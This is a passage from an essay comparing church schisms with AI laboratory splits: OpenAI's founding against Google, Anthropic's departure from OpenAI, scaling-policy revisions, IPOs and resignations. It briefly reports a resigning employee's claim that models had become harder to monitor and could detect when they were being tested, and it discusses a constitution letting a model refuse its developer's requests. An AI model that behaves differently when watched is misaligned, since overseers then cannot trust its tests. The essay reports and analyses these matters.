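| Funding | Members' gifts, where the parent had old endowments | Members' gifts, like the parent |
| Working methods | Grew closer to the parent's, with looser assent to the Confession | Kept the older doctrine and trained ministers separately |
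| Government | The same church courts, without patrons or state judges | The same church courts |
| People moving back | Nearly the whole body in 1929 | No return as a body |
| Outcome | Convergence, then reabsorption | Lasting difference |

The Free Church never gave up its opposition to patronage, but it did abandon the Establishment Principle, which Halsbury treated as one of its founding doctrines. That principle was not in dispute in 1843, because the Church of Scotland believed in it too. A breakaway group can therefore stay faithful to its reason for leaving while dropping something else that its founders and early donors thought essential.

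Funding and government do little to explain why the Free Church rejoined its parent and the Orthodox Presbyterians did not. The Orthodox Presbyterians raised money and ran their church in much the same way as their parent, while the Free Church was funded quite differently from the Church of Scotland. That difference later narrowed, because the Church of Scotland paid for its new parishes after 1846 by asking for donations, as the Free Church did.

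Timing matters more when judging a young breakaway. In 1848, five years after it formed, the Free Church was thriving, and one of its best-known preachers had denounced the parent church as "soul-destroying". At the same age, the Orthodox Presbyterians were few, had already split once and had lost their founder. Anyone making a forecast at that stage would probably have expected the Free Church to be the one that lasted on its own.

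## OpenAI, founded in 2015 as an alternative to Google

Departing members founded the churches in the last two sections, but most of OpenAI's founders had never worked at Google, the company they were reacting against. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had been a research scientist there, according to Fortune (2015). Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, came from the payments company Stripe. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

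Klepper's rule for chip firms treated the previous employer of the first-listed founder as the parent. OpenAI's announcement listed Sutskever first, which would make OpenAI a spin-off of Google. If Brockman, who was listed second, had been first, the parent would be Stripe, which is in a different industry, and OpenAI would not count as a spin-off.

So OpenAI is a weak example of a split but a useful comparison. It inherited little from Google, so if the two have grown alike, competition is a more likely cause than inheritance.

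### The founders' case

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, puts them in order, along with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Both sides chose emails that helped them, so gaps in the collection prove little.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned start-up-like pay. A month later he proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, who would decide what was "for the good of the world" when this wasn't obvious.

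Musk's main worry was DeepMind, which Google owned. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and that OpenAI was created for this reason. In a later interview he also attributed OpenAI's founding to late-night arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who he felt did not take the dangers of AI seriously. Musk and Page were friends, and neither worked for the other.

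OpenAI's public announcement (2015), dated 11 December, did not name Google. It described a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had insisted on that figure instead of $100 million so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever the others did not give. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he gave $38 million.

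The founders therefore thought three positions set them apart from Google. They would publish their work, owe nothing to investors, and not let any single owner control the most powerful AI. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, committed it to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

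These principles also helped with hiring. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that OpenAI would pay less than its rivals. By Iannaccone's argument about strict churches, low pay should have kept out people without much conviction. But on launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Some still gave up a lot of money; Facebook had offered one of them about $1.25 million a year.

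### Open publication

The founders never planned to publish everything forever. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk that giving AI away could be dangerous. Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing all the science was right for the short term and perhaps the medium term because it attracted recruits. Musk sent a one-word reply agreeing with him.

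The original announcement also qualified OpenAI's aim of distributing AI widely. Conn (2015) reproduced the press release in *OpenAI Announced*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends at "as possible". The older wording suits OpenAI better because it supports the claim that openness always had limits.

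But OpenAI also made the promise without qualification. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", according to Fortune (February 2026). Willison noted that it dropped those words in 2018. That January, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing, released larger versions in stages, and published the whole model that November. The decision to withhold it at first fits what Sutskever had written in 2016. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with a detailed paper, but outsiders could use the model only through a service OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the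 model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk about competition, which Sutskever's email had not mentioned. Karpathy warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, publishing its research would only help Google for free.

Altman also saw competitive uses for openness. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in Musk's case and quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, but it still keeps its strongest models closed.

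The difference in openness between OpenAI and Google may never have been as clear as OpenAI's name suggested. Karpathy also reported in his January 2018 email that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. OpenAI built its GPT models on a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

### Investors and control

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition.

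In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had about 100,000. He thought building AGI might take nearly $10 billion in hardware, and that OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year.

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that summer that OpenAI should set up a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, the post of chief executive and control at the start. His wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on 15 September. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan would let Musk end up with absolute control over AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought it made no sense to let Musk become the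 dictator instead. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

This refusal is the best evidence that the founders meant what they had written about control. They knew Musk, their most important backer, might leave because of it, and within months he did. In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they expected their shares to be valuable. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so much, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Sutskever was one of the directors who fired Altman six years later.

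Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy had pointed out that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, while Google's owner, Alphabet, earned a profit of about $20 billion. OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without billions of dollars a year, and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". Earlier copies blacked out the name, but Tech Emails, which publishes exhibits from the case, restores it.

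OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019. Investors could receive up to a fixed multiple of their investment. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. Investors had to agree that OpenAI's charter came before their profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

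OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 still described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That remained true of the nonprofit, but most of the staff now worked for the company. The switch to Microsoft also ended an odd arrangement in which OpenAI, founded as an alternative to Google, rented Google's computers. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing away from Google.

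### The restructuring of 2025 and Musk's lawsuit

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and held shares worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Those figures value the company at about $500 billion, so the nonprofit owned about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft.

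The nonprofit controls the company through its right to appoint and remove directors. It also has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.

Musk had first sued in 2024, in a complaint that described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). By the time the case reached a jury in 2026, he was asking for $134 billion. In May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, May 2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and enriched itself unjustly. The jury did not consider whether either claim was true. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

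Musk's complaint about donors' money resembled the one the Free Church minority took to the House of Lords in 1904. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, and the verdict did not settle the question.

The emails weaken Musk's complaint that OpenAI broke its original promise. Three weeks before the launch, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He also agreed that OpenAI should become less open and tried to take control of the for-profit version himself. When he sued, he had his own AI company, xAI. But these facts don't weaken the same complaint from a researcher who took lower pay because of the announcement.

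### Whether OpenAI became what it opposed

Critics argue that OpenAI's founders feared a rich company would develop AI in private and control it, and then built such a company themselves. Musk's version of this criticism exaggerates Microsoft's role, especially since 2025, because Microsoft has a minority stake and has given up some of its exclusive rights. The criticism is stronger if it leaves Microsoft out, because OpenAI withholds its methods partly to protect itself from competitors and now has shareholders who expect a return.

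OpenAI replies that the cost of its work forced the change. OpenAI (2024) argued that by early 2017 its research had shown it would need billions of dollars for computing, and that Musk himself had agreed a for-profit was the next step. Its lawyers similarly argued at the trial that OpenAI needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind. The emails support much of this. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions, and both amounts were far less than Google could spend.

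This reply holds only if OpenAI had to build the most capable models itself. Its charter did not require that, because OpenAI would also fulfill its mission if its work helped others build AGI that benefited everyone. A smaller OpenAI could have stayed a nonprofit and published safety research, but it would have had little power to stop Google from dominating the field. The founders wanted both a counterweight to Google and freedom from investors, but by 2017 they could no longer have both, and they chose the counterweight.

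A nonprofit still legally controls OpenAI, but its board has tested its power over the chief executive only once, when it failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

OpenAI's written commitments have also become weaker. The new principles it published in April 2026 contain fewer phrases such as "we commit" and more recommendations to governments and the industry, according to index.vn. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the promise to stop competing with a safer project is gone. Although nobody had ever asked OpenAI to keep that promise and it would have been hard to enforce, it was the part of the charter that most clearly put safety ahead of winning.

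### The five questions for OpenAI

OpenAI has kept only one of its three founding positions, the rule against a single owner, and mainly in its legal structure. It gave up its freedom from investors within four years of its founding and most of its openness within eight.

OpenAI still depends on outside investors because it spends more than it earns, while Google can pay for AI out of the profits of its other businesses. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion in June, when OpenAI took a first step toward selling shares to the public. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December OpenAI had cut its fundraising targets to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than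 it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

A stock market listing would make OpenAI more like Google in form, but OpenAI would still need investors more than Google does. That probably leaves it less free to slow down or hold back a product than Google, the company it was meant to improve on. In 2018, Karpathy warned Musk that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions.

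The two laboratories have borrowed each other's methods since the start. OpenAI took its model design from Google, and Sutskever reported in 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. As with the planar process in chips, shared methods are weak evidence that one organization split from another.

Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet through special shares. Nobody at OpenAI has a comparable block of votes, but its chief executive has proved almost as hard to remove as a founder with such shares.

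A few people did go back to Google. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman described in 2016 as the best researcher at Google Brain, joined OpenAI that year and had returned to Google by January 2018. Durk Kingma, one of OpenAI's founding members, moved to Google later in 2018. Sutskever did not return to Google when he left OpenAI in 2024. By then OpenAI had a spin-off of its own, Anthropic, founded three years earlier.

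## Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who left OpenAI

Anthropic is a much clearer case of a split than OpenAI. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director, and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that made the company well known. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and early the next year they started a company to do the same kind of work. They brought much of OpenAI's expertise in building large language models.

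### Why the founders left

The founders have usually said they left over safety. Dario Amodei gave a fuller account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group had left because of Microsoft's investment or because it objected to selling AI, and pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things and whether the people in charge were trustworthy. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

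In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo describing two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal company would be 75% public good and 25% market.

Keach Hagey described the memo in a March 2026 report for the Wall Street Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. Her account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, describes considerable personal grievance alongside the dispute over safety. In 2017 OpenAI, under pressure from Musk, fired between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. Around the same time, Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments, including all the nuclear powers on the United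 Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning.

After Musk left in 2018, Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman kept Brockman and Sutskever from running the laboratory. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Later Dario and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the GPT project. Dario was angry when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of getting colleagues to complain about him to the board, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. When Altman asked Dario to stay, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

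Hagey's sources were describing rivals while both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had reasons to make the other side look bad. But the eight engineers who left Shockley had a similar mixture of reasons for leaving. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a dissenter who gains influence becomes less likely to leave. Amodei gained influence in 2019, when Altman agreed to make him vice president of research, but he left about a year later anyway. By then he no longer wanted to answer to Altman.

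So the dispute was about how much weight safety should carry, how commercial the laboratory should be, and whether its leaders could be trusted. Anthropic's founders can keep to their position on the last point simply by not working for Altman or Brockman again. Keeping to their positions on the first two is harder, because those affect what Anthropic builds, sells and promises.

### Holding Claude back, then selling it

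At first Anthropic tried not to speed up the field. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to hasten progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, and argued that Claude was by then closer in capability to models the public could already use.

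Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 is good evidence that the founders meant what they said, since by waiting the company may have lost the early lead that ChatGPT gave OpenAI. The restraint did not last long, and in March 2024 Anthropic announced that its largest Claude 3 model beat its rivals on most of the common tests. Anthropic argues that it should compete because safety research needs the most capable models and a leading laboratory can set an example for the others. Critics reply that selling one of the best models makes other laboratories hurry, whatever the seller's motives. Anthropic came close to conceding this when it explained why it had held back Claude.

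Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second in 2022, when he still ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that took AI risk seriously early on. Google and Amazon began investing in 2023, and Microsoft had joined them by late 2025.

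Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June 2026, thanks largely to its early focus on business customers. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter. Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can only afford this if it keeps growing very quickly, so slowing down would be costly.

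Anthropic began the process of listing its shares on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later, using some of the same banks, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November after it sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI had by then postponed its own listing.

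One commercial difference remains between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic advertises it. Its commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot. Hagey reported that Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, and that people inside Anthropic called its strategy the "healthy alternative". Armand Mauss thought the Mormons had become stricter again partly because they feared losing their distinct identity. Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful company, has a similar reason to keep some differences visible, even as it comes to depend on the same sources of money as its rivals.

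### The scaling policy and its revisions

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next step up, while Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

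Anthropic's own log of the revisions gives the main changes up to May 2026. The last column is a judgement about each.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development; separate thresholds for automating and for greatly accelerating AI research | More detailed |
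| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; public goals and regular risk reports instead | Looser on training, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
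| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Hard to classify |

When it revised its policy in 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated it. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic missed a deadline and then moved it, but the delay was trivial and Anthropic didn't have to disclose it.

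The May 2025 change was small but awkwardly timed. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It widened this exclusion in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model, and called the change a minor revision.

The February 2026 rewrite of the policy mattered far more. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high either. It added that governments had done little and that some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model's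 weights, the numbers that make it work, was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own goals are public but not binding, and it promised to grade its own progress on them. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* noted that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, although it turned some future ones into recommendations for the industry.

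According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though the insider admitted that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Anthropic used this reserved power after less than three years. In 1904 The Spectator had advised churches to reserve the power to change their creeds in just this way.

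The timing supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. So it gave up the promise to stop as it approached the point where the promise might have applied. But the policy did have an effect before then. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters for weapons-related questions to comply with it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

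OpenAI published revised principles about two months after Anthropic's rewrite, and they left out its promise to stop competing with a safer project. By the end of April 2026, each company had dropped its most demanding safety promise. Both promises concerned what the company would do if safety and competition conflicted.

The new risk reports also made Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk.

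### The Pentagon and Claude's constitution

The strongest evidence that Anthropic still differs from OpenAI is its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal came in the same weeks as the rewrite. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued the administration. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. In a message to all of Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's account of the deal "safety theater" and some of Altman's statements "straight up lies", Goldman reported. Altman had already accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" over its Super Bowl campaign.

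Anthropic risked losing a large customer by refusing, which makes its refusal more convincing than a published principle. But it was willing to do military work, and during the dispute American forces were using a targeting system that included Claude in their campaign against Iran. The difference between the two companies was fairly narrow. They disagreed about particular uses and about who should set the limits. Amodei and Brockman had argued over a related question in 2017, which was which governments should be allowed to buy AGI.

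The penalty did not stop Anthropic from growing. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, more than three times the rate in early March. Because Anthropic could afford to refuse, the refusal is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a principle threatened its survival.

A second difference is Claude's constitution, especially the freedom it gives Claude to refuse Anthropic's own requests. Jeremy, the Anthropic employee who objected to the comparison with a monastery, said that the company explains its principles so that Claude can act sensibly where a rule would fail. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI found the freedom to refuse "a bit terrifying". He wanted AI that might push back, or refuse because of the law or company policy, but would otherwise do what people ask. Mowshowitz, who records the exchange in *What is Anthropic?*, doubted that OpenAI was really building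 tools, since its products already act as agents.

Nobody at OpenAI was arguing about what character a model should have in 2020, when GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and had no settled character. Fairchild's biggest technical difference from Shockley's company, the planar process, also appeared after the split. Anthropic's constitution can therefore be a lasting difference from OpenAI without being evidence that the founders kept to the position that led them to leave.

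### The trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, sets out who can overrule the company's leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can generally remove a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic describes them as experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. Shareholders elect the other directors, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes in those elections. Many of the large business partners that invested hold non-voting shares.

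Like OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's trust appoints directors, but it owns no part of the company. Anthropic's founders hold about half of the votes for the other directors, whereas Google's founders hold about half of the votes for the whole board.

It is unclear how independent the trust would be in a crisis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it. He expected the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and he thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic has been giving the trust more to do. Since April the company has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they wrote the closing commentary in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). But the trustees have never publicly removed a director or overruled Amodei. OpenAI's board also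 looked powerful, but its attempt to fire Altman failed.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders are members of the company that holds the votes. Three of Fairchild's eight founders left within four years, as did several of OpenAI's. Anthropic's founding group has stayed together unusually well, perhaps because its members chose one another after years of quarrels with other people.

### Coxon's resignation and the call to leave

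Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his claims that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives softened their language for the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he left because of the pressure to win, combined with models that were getting harder to monitor and could now detect when they were being tested. He gave up equity in Anthropic about ten weeks before the shares went on sale.

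Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

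Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the risk and disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic. In 2020, by contrast, the people leaving OpenAI believed that a more careful laboratory could improve matters. Amodei (2026) still makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so it matters who they are. Coxon's experience counts against this argument, because Anthropic had recruited people who took the danger seriously and they were racing anyway.

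On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. His advice went further than Anthropic's founders had gone in 2020, when they left OpenAI and immediately started another laboratory.

Nobody had announced a new laboratory in response to either appeal by early December 2026. This is unsurprising. In Klepper and Thompson's model, dissenters found new firms to pursue strategies their employers rejected, but someone who thinks every leading laboratory is moving too fast would only add another competitor by founding one. Training a leading model also costs far more than it did in 2021. The eight engineers could buy enough equipment with $1.38 million, and the holiness preachers who left the Methodists needed little more than a hall. People who leave Anthropic over safety are more likely to go to universities,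 pressure groups or organisations such as METR, which cannot be compared with Anthropic as rival laboratories.

### Twice the pace

Anthropic was speeding up its work while its staff argued about slowing down. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published an essay arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced AI work. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to bring in rules that would hold back its competitors, while Mollick said that a laboratory contains marketers and lawyers as well as people who are sincerely worried.

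On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was then about a month into an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research.

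Under Anthropic's policy, the company crosses a threshold when its models improve at double the normal pace, AI's contribution to research is a substantial part of the reason, and the acceleration seems likely to increase further. Expecting such a doubling is enough to cross it. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

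On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In November it also deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

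Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for more detailed records of its AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also calls for ambitious security research and further risk reports. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy in force until February required safeguards at a comparable threshold for accelerated research, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet those requirements in time.

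Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for not publishing research on making models more capable. The reason may be sincere, but secrecy also protects a company from its competitors, and OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Anthropic did give METR access and let it publish its conclusions, which is more than Anthropic's policy required in 2023.

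Anthropic answers the charge that it abandoned its pledge by saying that governments should bind everyone, so the strength of the law it asks for is a fair test of that answer. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had prepared for Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies.

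Mowshowitz had read the October filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself and that its business plan depended on AI that improves AI. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz hadn't expected this. No rule required the pause, and the new shareholders had reason to dislike it. But it applied to releasing models, whereas the pledge Anthropic dropped in February had also covered training them. Anthropic had also released its latest models only about three weeks earlier, so the pause had affected it very little by early December.

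## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, 2024 to 2026

Two of OpenAI's leaders left in 2024 and started new laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and promised that it would build only one thing, a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with no comparable promise. Both founders hired from the same small pool of researchers and raised money from some of the same investors. Comparing their laboratories is therefore about as close as the field comes to testing whether a strict founding principle changes what a splinter laboratory does.

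### The promise of June 2024

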